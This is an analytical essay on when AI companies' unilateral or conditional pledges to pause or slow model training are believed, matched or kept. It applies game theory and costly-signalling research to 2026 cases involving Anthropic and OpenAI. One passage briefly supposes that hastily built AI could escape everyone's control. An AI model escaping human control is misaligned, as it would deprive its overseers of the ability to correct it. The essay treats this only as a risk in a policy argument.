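# When Unilateral Pledges to Restrain AI Development Are Accepted or Dismissed

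## What a unilateral restraint pledge is and what it means to accept one

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, citing safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and most computation-heavy stage of training. In a unilateral restraint pledge like this one, one actor, usually a company or a government, promises to limit its own activity without proof that others will do the same. Governments made such pledges about weapons long before AI companies made them about models. In both fields, the pledger bears the burden immediately, while much of the benefit depends on others, who may not believe the promise and may gain by ignoring it.

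### Promises, acts and conditions

A pledge of restraint is a statement about future conduct, which is separate from the restraint itself. A company can hold back and say little about it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not write about how this had reduced its lead until October. A company can also make a promise that requires nothing of it for years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) before OpenAI did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the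 time, cites this clause as an example of a step against a harmful race.

That clause has a trigger, but it does not require restraint from anyone else. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop or slow down only if named others do so too. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Tech Trenches post describes Anthropic's June position as a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one rival would always refuse. A conditional pledge does require nothing of its maker until the others join, but the maker attaches the condition to avoid being the only one to stop.

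An actor can pledge a small limit unconditionally while refusing to promise a large one on any terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that this left open whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party.

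Pledges also differ in what they limit. A developer may train fewer models or train them later, keep trained models from customers, or restrict its own use of a finished model, for instance by barring it from work on the next one. Anthropic's announcement included all three kinds of limit. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* lists the postponed pretraining, postponed launches of some models, and a trial 14-day waiting period before new models help to improve later ones.

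To a rival, these are very different concessions. A developer that limits only release can keep learning from its unreleased models and using them in-house, so its competitive position hardly changes. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A rival would therefore value a limit on training more but find it harder to check.

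### Believed, matched, kept

When people say that a pledge was accepted or dismissed, they may be talking about whether others believed it, whether others matched it by doing the same, or whether the pledger kept it. Each of these can happen without the other two. To illustrate, suppose that a company called Alder promises to train no new model for six months, and that Birch is its closest competitor.

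Birch's managers know Alder's managers well and are sure the pledge is sincere. They keep training anyway, to win Alder's customers while Alder's training is paused. After three months, Alder's board looks at the sales figures and orders training to resume. Birch believed the pledge but did not match it, and Alder did not keep it.

Now suppose that Birch's managers think Alder is bluffing. Birch still matches the pledge, announcing a six-month stop and observing it, because its own engineers are threatening to leave for whichever company looks more careful. The managers are right about Alder, which trains in secret throughout.

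Alternatively, Alder might stop training for exactly six months but let no visitors into its data centres. Its critics dismiss the announcement as publicity, and Birch keeps training. Alder has then kept its pledge, but the pledge has had no other effect.

Real cases are less clean. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. thezvi called the promise excellent in both cases and judged that neither company had delivered the full access it described, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. On that account OpenAI matched the pledge in words, and both companies kept it in part. (Strictly, this was a promise to let outsiders in rather than to do less, but it can go wrong in the same ways.)

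Believing a pledge involves judging both whether it is sincere and whether the pledger can keep it. Birch may be sure that Alder's managers are sincere and still doubt that they can hold out against their investors. Birch's decision depends on how likely Alder is to restrain itself, and sincerity is only one factor in that. Matching is also ambiguous, because a rival that slows down for its own reasons looks the same from outside as one that is following an example.

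Only a rival can match a pledge, but other audiences help determine whether making one benefits the pledger. A government can match another government's pledge, and it can turn a company's promise into an industry-wide rule. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wanted in legislation. Investors can punish a company for lost revenue. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk factor in its share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before it presented the delay to everyone else as a safety measure. The public can respond as customers and voters.

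Employees may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they can leave, refuse to join, or report a breach. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but if his account is accurate, it is a real example of Birch's second case, because the rival copies the practice to keep its staff, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's motives. Employees have also petitioned for an international framework to slow development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories from leading AI companies, who said that competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing down by itself.

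### Why a rival may believe a pledge and still race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two reasons a rival might not match a pledge. A rival deciding whether to match might score the possible results by how much it likes them: 3 if both sides restrain themselves, 2 if it races while the pledger holds back, 1 if both race, and −1 if it restrains itself while the pledger secretly races.

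| | Pledger restrains itself | Pledger races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains itself | 3 | −1 |
| Rival races | 2 | 1 |

These payoffs define an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will. A rival certain that the pledger would hold back would do the same, because restraint would give it 3 and racing only 2. If certain that the pledger would race, it would race too, because racing would give it 1 and restraint −1. If it is unsure, its choice depends on the probability p that the pledger will hold back.

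Matching brings 3 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p:

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

Racing brings 2 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p:

2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Matching is the better choice when 4p − 1 is greater than p + 1, which simplifies to p > 2/3.

That figure, 2/3, is the rival's trust threshold, the probability of the other side's restraint above which restraint is the rival's better choice. A rival that has no idea what the pledger will do, and so puts the chance of restraint at one half, expects a payoff of 1 from matching and 1.5 from racing. It therefore races, though both sides would do better if both stopped. Askell and colleagues state the same comparison in general form for two AI companies.

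The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals what the rival loses by matching a pledger that cheats (here 1 − (−1) = 2), divided by the sum of that loss and what the rival gains by matching an honest pledger (3 − 2 = 1). If the rival's payoff for restraining alone were 0 instead of −1, the threshold would fall to 1/2; if it were −3, the threshold would rise to 4/5. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game with a great deal to gain from mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs, fitted to their description of the game, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, which puts the threshold at 1/9. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the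 assumption that mutual restraint is worth much more than any other outcome.

If racing alone brings the rival 4 instead of the 2 in the table, perhaps because the market goes to whoever arrives first, the value of racing becomes 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Matching would be better only if 4p − 1 exceeded 3p + 1, which would require p to be greater than 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Greater trust narrows the advantage of racing from 2 points, when the rival is sure of being cheated, to 1 point, when it is sure the pledger is honest, so even a rival that completely believes the pledge has reason not to match it.

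A conditional pledge can change this if the pledger can see what the rival does and has bound itself to do the same. The rival can then no longer race alone. It gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, so it chooses restraint. An unconditional pledge doesn't have this effect, because the rival can still get 4 by racing alone.

There is dispute over which game AI developers are playing. Axios calls their position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, while any company or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. But this description also fits the assurance game, where restraint alone is also the worst outcome. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether a company would keep racing if it were certain that the others had stopped, and a petition against competitive pressure does not show that.

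Whether a state would match a rival's pause may depend on whether it leads or trails in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models one leading state and one trailing state. It examines how bad a loss of control over AI must look to each state before it pauses alongside a pausing rival, and how bad before it pauses even though the rival races. For some values, the result is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. For higher values, both pause regardless. In other cases, it is rational for the leader to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The laggard would then not match the leader's pledge even if the leader kept it and the laggard fully believed it.

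Both games assume that the players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but this assumption can fail. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both cut corners and 1 each if both play safe. The choice is a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over the race. Players who are always safe expect 59 in total, while players who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety has the higher expected total once the risk over the whole race passes about 13 per cent. Developers who disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about whether they face a dilemma at all.

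The payoffs can also change when the same companies interact repeatedly. Askell and colleagues observe that the threat of retaliation then reduces the gain from racing alone, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. They add that very rapid progress in AI would weaken this effect, because a short race leaves little opportunity for retaliation.

There are four views on how to treat a pledge in these conditions. The most sceptical is that rivals should dismiss any pledge that nobody can verify, since an insincere company can make the same promise as a sincere one. Others would believe a pledge that requires the pledger to give something up, because a bluffer would be less willing to do so. A third view is that the receiver's prior beliefs and interests may determine the response before the pledge is made. The fourth is that the pledger should go first anyway,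 because restraint that continues for long enough can create the trust that was missing at the start.

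## The case for dismissing pledges that nobody can verify

A sceptic can doubt an AI company's restraint pledge even while believing that the company is honest. The company may find, a few months later, that keeping its promise has become a mistake. If it keeps the promise while everyone else races, it may lose its position without making anyone safer.

### Why a promise may carry no information

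Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer, Rayco, that must give a recruit, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, when only Sally knows how able she is. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, Rayco can believe what she says about it, because she would gain nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would then claim to be able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

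A restraint pledge resembles the second case. Whether Alder, the imaginary company above, means to stop training or to continue in secret, it gains if its competitor Birch stops. Suppose that before the announcement Birch thinks an honest Alder and a bluffing Alder equally likely. Once Alder has promised, the probability that it is honest is

½ / (½ + ½m)

where m is the probability that a bluffing Alder would make the promise. If every bluffer would make it, m is 1 and the result is ½, exactly where Birch started. Birch's trust threshold in the assurance game was 2/3, which it would pass only if m were below ½. But a bluffer has no reason to hold back from a promise that costs nothing.

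Two parties' interests often overlap only partly. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a well-informed sender can then reveal roughly, but not exactly, where the truth lies, and that closer interests allow more informative messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a simple version that can be applied here. Suppose Alder has tested a new model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 1, while Birch considers every value equally likely. Birch wants to slow down by as much as the danger warrants. Alder wants Birch to slow down by 0.1 more than that, so Birch can't trust an exact figure from Alder.

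Alder can, however, credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Birch slows down by 0.15 if it hears "below" and by 0.65 if it hears "above", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 0.3, Alder would like Birch to slow down by 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which report it makes. It prefers the lower response when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when the danger is above 0.3, so it tells the truth. If Alder wanted Birch to slow down by 0.25 more than the danger warrants, even this report would not be credible. A rival may therefore learn something from a developer's warning about its own test results even when it would learn nothing from the developer's promise to stop.

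A promise differs from a warning because the speaker controls whether the promise comes true. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

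The sceptic's case is harder to make in the assurance game. Farrell and Rabin discuss an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Both get 9 if they hunt stag together and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0, while the other gets 8 from the rabbits. By the formula given earlier, the trust threshold is 7/8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed will want to keep it. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since he then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument, but suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag.

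Laboratory results slightly favor Farrell and Rabin. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports a test of Sobel and Crawford's theory. Subjects conveyed less information when their interests diverged, as predicted, but they consistently told more of the truth than the theory allows. Farrell and Rabin also mention studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treated it as an assurance game, cooperating if they expected the other player to cooperate. Companies racing for a large market have more at stake, so these findings are weak grounds for trusting their promises.

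### Why an honest company may break its promise

Suppose Alder is honest and Birch knows it. Alder is four months ahead of Birch and promises to pause training for six months, expecting Birch to do the same. Alder's managers value each month of the pause at 1 point, for the safety work it allows, and would count falling behind Birch as a loss of 10. If Birch keeps training, it catches up after four months. A fifth month of pausing would gain Alder 1 point and lose it 10, so Alder resumes training.

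Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Birch's managers can make the same calculation on the day of the announcement, so they will expect Alder to hold back for at most four months if Birch races, however sincerely Alder promised six. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, Alder's promise would not be secure even if Birch matched it. With the payoffs used earlier, once Birch has stopped, Alder gets 4 by resuming and only 3 by keeping its word.

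How far the fear of retaliation can hold such a promise together depends on how likely the companies are to meet again. Suppose that each round leads to another with probability q, and that a company that cheats once faces an all-out race from then on. Keeping the promise brings 3 in every round, while cheating brings 4 once and 1 in each later round. Keeping it is at least as good if

3/(1 − q) ≥ 4 + q/(1 − q)

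which simplifies to q ≥ 1/3. If racing alone brought 21 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, q would have to be at least 9/10.

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* takes this argument to its extreme. It argues that whoever first reaches superintelligence may end the game, because nobody could then retaliate, and that each step of progress makes the final push easier. It also claims that cooperation requires some chance that the game will continue forever. That claim is too strong, because cooperation can hold in the calculation above even though the game is certain to end eventually. The size of the prize is a more serious obstacle to cooperation, especially since a player can choose when to seize it.

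A commenter on the essay doubted that a company would gain anything by cheating. If hastily built AI could escape everyone's control, the cheater would lose along with everybody else and would have no reason to hurry. The author replied that a pause would then favour the most reckless actors, since they are the ones who would cheat. Which of them is right depends on whether rivals agree about the risk, because a company that thinks the fears are overblown would still expect to gain by cheating.

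### What a lone pause achieves

Now suppose Alder stops for the full six months and Birch trains throughout. Birch finishes two months ahead, and the danger comes from its models instead of Alder's. This is the futility argument. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic wants a collective pause because a laboratory that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

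"Futile" is an exaggeration, however. For the first four months of Alder's pause, nobody has a more capable model than the one Alder already had. As long as Birch doesn't speed up, the world's most advanced AI arrives four months later than it would have. A leader that stops alone can therefore delay the most advanced AI by about the length of its lead, but it gives up that lead. A company that is already behind causes no such delay by stopping.

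Leads in AI may be short. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is a 2026 proposal for a joint pledge by AI researchers. One commenter used a capability index to estimate that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If the estimate is roughly right and the leader paused alone for a year, less trusted companies would be ahead for most of that year.

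In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make a moderate version of the futility argument. They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

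In their account, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and nobody should be able to use the pause to get ahead in secret. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

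Favaro and Clark wrote that if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This is a forecast of Anthropic's conduct, which is weaker than a promise. The condition is also narrower than the Tech Trenches post suggests, since it covers only developers at or near the frontier rather than every rival, though Favaro and Clark did not say how close to the frontier a developer must be to count.

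A system for verifying pledges would be hard to build. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the materials needed for training have many other uses. Anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify limits on complex technology, but added that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

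Others in the industry made similar statements during 2026. Clark told CNN that in the car he was driving "all I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the petition in which AI employees said that no laboratory could ease off alone. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs absurd, given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as one of several insiders who wanted governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint on everyone. Fortune (2026) cited unnamed experts who thought that no single company could credibly slow down alone.

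OpenAI's official position differed slightly. In a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted in June, the company wrote that no one laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. This claim is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if a unilateral pause worked. Axios reported that unnamed US policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI.

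These statements are weak evidence that a pause by one company would fail. Companies benefit from the idea that nobody can stop alone, because it lets them call for restraint while they continue training. "We would stop if everyone did" is also a pledge that nobody can verify, so the sceptic should discount it too. Anthropic's announcement of a delay in November also shows that a company can slow some of its work without waiting for a joint agreement.

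Sceptics can also point to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories in an open letter to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, attributes this to mistrust, because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, but laboratories would also have carried on if they thought the risk was small or the letter misguided.

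### Pledges that bind only when others sign

Most sceptics who still want restraint favour a conditional pledge. The usual form is an assurance contract, which binds its signatories only once enough people have signed, so signing early is safe.

Suppose five developers are considering a six-month pause. Each gets a payoff of 1 if all five race and 3 if all five pause. If four pause and one races, the racer gets 4 and the others get 2 each. The table shows one developer's payoff for signing or refusing under two contracts, one that binds only if all five sign and one that binds once four have signed.

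| How many of the other four have signed | Binds at five: sign | Binds at five: refuse | Binds at four: sign | Binds at four: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Under the contract that needs all five developers to sign, a developer never does worse by signing than by refusing, and it does better by signing when the other four have signed. As with the conditional pledge between two companies, nobody can race while the others pause. But any one developer can block the pause. A contract that binds its signers once four have signed can survive one refusal, but a developer that expects the other four to sign does better by staying out. All five may then wait, each hoping to be the one left free to race.

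An assurance contract removes the fear of stopping alone, but it doesn't prevent secret cheating once it takes effect. The figures in the table assume that signatories stop. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes one way to enforce such an agreement. Developers would sign a contract under which a third party tests their models for dangerous capabilities. If any model failed, its developer would notify the others, and all of them would pause work on similar models until they had met agreed safety thresholds. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes, and a developer that broke the agreement would pay a penalty.

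Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign. They noted that a company could pay the penalty and carry on, and that some lawyers and scholars think such cooperation would break US and EU competition law. They preferred a version in which every developer hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and informs the other developers. Even then, they expected a company to accept the risk only if it trusted the auditor and its main competitors took part.

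The researchers' proposal would apply the same principle to employees. A researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the leading laboratories signed the same statement. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading laboratories. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. An organiser would keep their names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish a running total for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A".

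The trigger depends on the laboratory with the fewest signatures. If N were 50, a thousand signatures at each of six laboratories would not trigger the pledge while the seventh had 49. The seventh might well be Chinese, since the author expects researchers in China to face closer government scrutiny and perhaps punishments worse than losing a job. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find another sponsor if dismissed. The organiser would also have to confirm where each person works without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no way to check a work email address without some risk.

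A walkout may also become less effective as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The proposal's author thinks laboratories still need their researchers, but agreed with a commenter that the time when a walkout would matter may be ending.

### If the condition is never met

The Tech Trenches objection that one rival would always refuse is strongest when a pause must include both American and Chinese laboratories. A commentary from the National University of Singapore argues that AI is now so central to US-China rivalry that complying with even a coordinated pause would be strategically irrational for either country. If so, a company that promises to stop once every other laboratory stops can look responsible while continuing to train indefinitely.

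Defenders can reply that a conditional pledge reveals who refuses. Under the contract that requires all five developers to sign, a company that prefers a joint pause to a race loses nothing by signing. If it refuses, it can no longer justify racing by saying it fears stopping alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* makes a similar argument about employees. Many signatures would show governments that many researchers would make personal sacrifices to slow AI down, even if the walkout never happened. If few signed, governments would have evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

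This reply works better for refusals than for signatures. A company that is sure a competitor will refuse can sign without ever having to stop, so its signature is weak evidence of its intentions. A refusal is stronger evidence, though the company may have refused because it distrusted the inspectors or because its lawyers feared a competition case. Governments could test those explanations by offering a trusted auditor and a legal exemption, then asking the company again.

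## The case for believing pledges that cost something

If a bluffing Alder would promise restraint as readily as an honest one, Birch learns nothing from the promise. Economists and political scientists have therefore looked for costly signals, which are acts that sincere actors are more willing to take than insincere ones because of what they would have to give up. A company that can send such a signal may not need inspectors to convince a rival.

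### Binding oneself and paying to be believed

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its threat to stand and fight becomes believable.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his captive, but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the captive confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that silence would be in the captive's own interest. He also observed that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because few people would do business with a company that could freely break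 its contracts.

A similar device would help Alder, which came out 8 points ahead in the earlier example by ending its six-month pause early. If resuming early meant forfeiting a bond worth 12 points, Alder would complete the pause, and Birch could work this out on the day of the announcement.

A cost can also be informative when it binds nobody. Michael Spence showed this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using a model in which employers can't observe an applicant's ability. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker, who finds studying harder, 1. Education teaches nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

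The able worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 if she studies, more than the 1 she gets if she doesn't. The less able worker would get only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so she doesn't. Employers then find that educated workers are more able, although education did not make them more able. Only the able worker studies if employers ask for between 1 and 2 units of education. If they asked for 0.8, both workers would study, and if they asked for 2.5, neither would.

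Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) brought both ideas into the study of international relations. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, such as making a commitment that would anger voters if broken. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance on mobilising troops, and can't recover it whether or not they follow through. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

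Real acts often combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state that mobilises pays for its troops whether or not it fights, and also becomes more likely to win if it does. In his model, which includes both effects, some leaders still bluff. A costly signal is therefore not always proof of sincerity, and a receiver has to judge how strong the evidence is.

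### How far a pledge should move a rival

Suppose that before any announcement, Birch assigns a probability of 0.4 (its prior) to Alder being sincere. For simplicity, Alder keeps its pledge if and only if it is sincere. Birch's trust threshold is 2/3, as in the assurance game described at the start, so it will race unless something raises its estimate past that threshold.

Alder now issues a press release promising to pause. Birch thinks that 90 per cent of sincere companies would issue one, and so would 80 per cent of insincere companies. The probability that Alder is sincere becomes

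(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

Birch has barely moved, and it keeps training. If Alder instead makes a pledge so expensive to break that only 20 per cent of insincere companies would make it, while 90 per cent of sincere ones still would, the result is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

This is above 2/3, so Birch matches the pause.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere actor would make the pledge divided by the probability that an insincere one would. It is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for the press release and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the expensive pledge. The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

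odds after the pledge = odds before the pledge × likelihood ratio

A prior of 0.4 means odds of 2/3, and a threshold of 2/3 means odds of 2. Birch therefore matches if the likelihood ratio is above 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3. For any prior P and threshold T, the rival matches if

likelihood ratio > [T / (1 − T)] ÷ [P / (1 − P)]

A very suspicious rival whose prior is 0.1 needs much stronger evidence, with a ratio above 18. A pledge that 90 per cent of sincere companies would make would persuade Birch only if fewer than 5 per cent of insincere companies would make it too. Two pledges with a ratio of 4.5 each would be enough if they were independent, because 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. But pledges by the same company are rarely independent, since an insincere company rich enough to afford one can probably afford another.

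Silence is informative too. If Birch knows that Alder could have made the expensive pledge but didn't, the probability that Alder is sincere falls from 0.4 to about 0.08. Once one developer makes such a pledge, others may come under suspicion for not making it.

The result also depends on whether a sincere company can keep its word. If a sincere Alder would hold out against its investors only 80 per cent of the time, then after the expensive pledge Birch should put the chance of restraint at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is below its threshold. A bond could also solve this problem, because it gives Alder a reason to hold out and gives Birch evidence that Alder intends to.

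### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek (2020), extends Fearon's two kinds of signal to four. It classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. The table gives examples of actions an AI developer could take to support a promise to pause training.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
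|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | Paying a fee to cancel an order for chips |
| Reducible | At once | The developer recovers some or all of the cost | Leaving a deposit with a trustee, who returns it if no training run takes place |
| Installment | Later | None | Signing a contract to pay outside inspectors for three years |
| Tied hands | Later | The developer pays nothing | Agreeing to forfeit a large sum if training starts early |

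One action can carry several of these costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek also distinguishes installments that the sender can't escape from those it can stop paying. An outsider should give less weight to the second kind, unless something else ties the sender's hands.

Reducible costs include preparations that reduce what a party would lose by carrying out its promise or threat. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The United States then had less to lose from war, which made Kennedy's threat more believable. A developer could similarly prepare for a pause by moving engineers and computers to safety research beforehand.

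Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Quek varied the kind of cost between experiments. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

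| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made the threat more credible only when the sender could recover them. Large costs made it clearly more credible than a threat with no cost in every case except installments, where the difference could be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

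Wording may partly explain the advantage of reducible costs. All four threats in the first column have a cost of zero, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the whole effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands score almost the same, so the steep rise for reducible costs is due in large part to their low starting point.

Judging a threat credible is also different from acting on that judgement. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, an earlier set of experiments by Quek, found that players with more resolve were more willing to sink costs, but that doing so did not make their opponents give way more often. However, the costs in those games were only 2 out of 10, and the later study found that sunk costs of that size had no effect on credibility either. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo,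 Kertzer and Renshon put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was, as they did for the general public. Experienced decision-makers therefore seem to respond to costly signals, at least in surveys.

All these experiments concern threats, and sunk costs may work less well for promises of restraint. Suppose Alder burns money to convince Birch that it will pause. With the payoffs used earlier, an honest Alder would get 3 instead of 1 if Birch believed it and stopped, so it would burn up to 2 points. A bluffing Alder would get 4 from racing alone, so it would burn up to 3 and could match any sum that an honest Alder would burn.

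A penalty for breaking the promise doesn't have this weakness. If the penalty is more than 1 point, the bluffer gets less than 3 points from racing while Birch is stopped, so it would do better to keep its word. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore set a penalty for breaking its promise.

### Anthropic's delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) is a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), tracking of how data centres use AI chips (installment costs), and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs).

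One of its case studies compares two attempts by AI companies to show that they took safety seriously. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a "system card" describing the model's risks. Researchers interested in those risks welcomed the card. But the authors thought it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT's success had led competitors to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews, and Google had created a fast track for product approvals.

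Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic might have earned in the meantime as an installment cost, and concluded that the delay made its safety commitments more credible. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so company loyalty can't explain her praise for a competitor.

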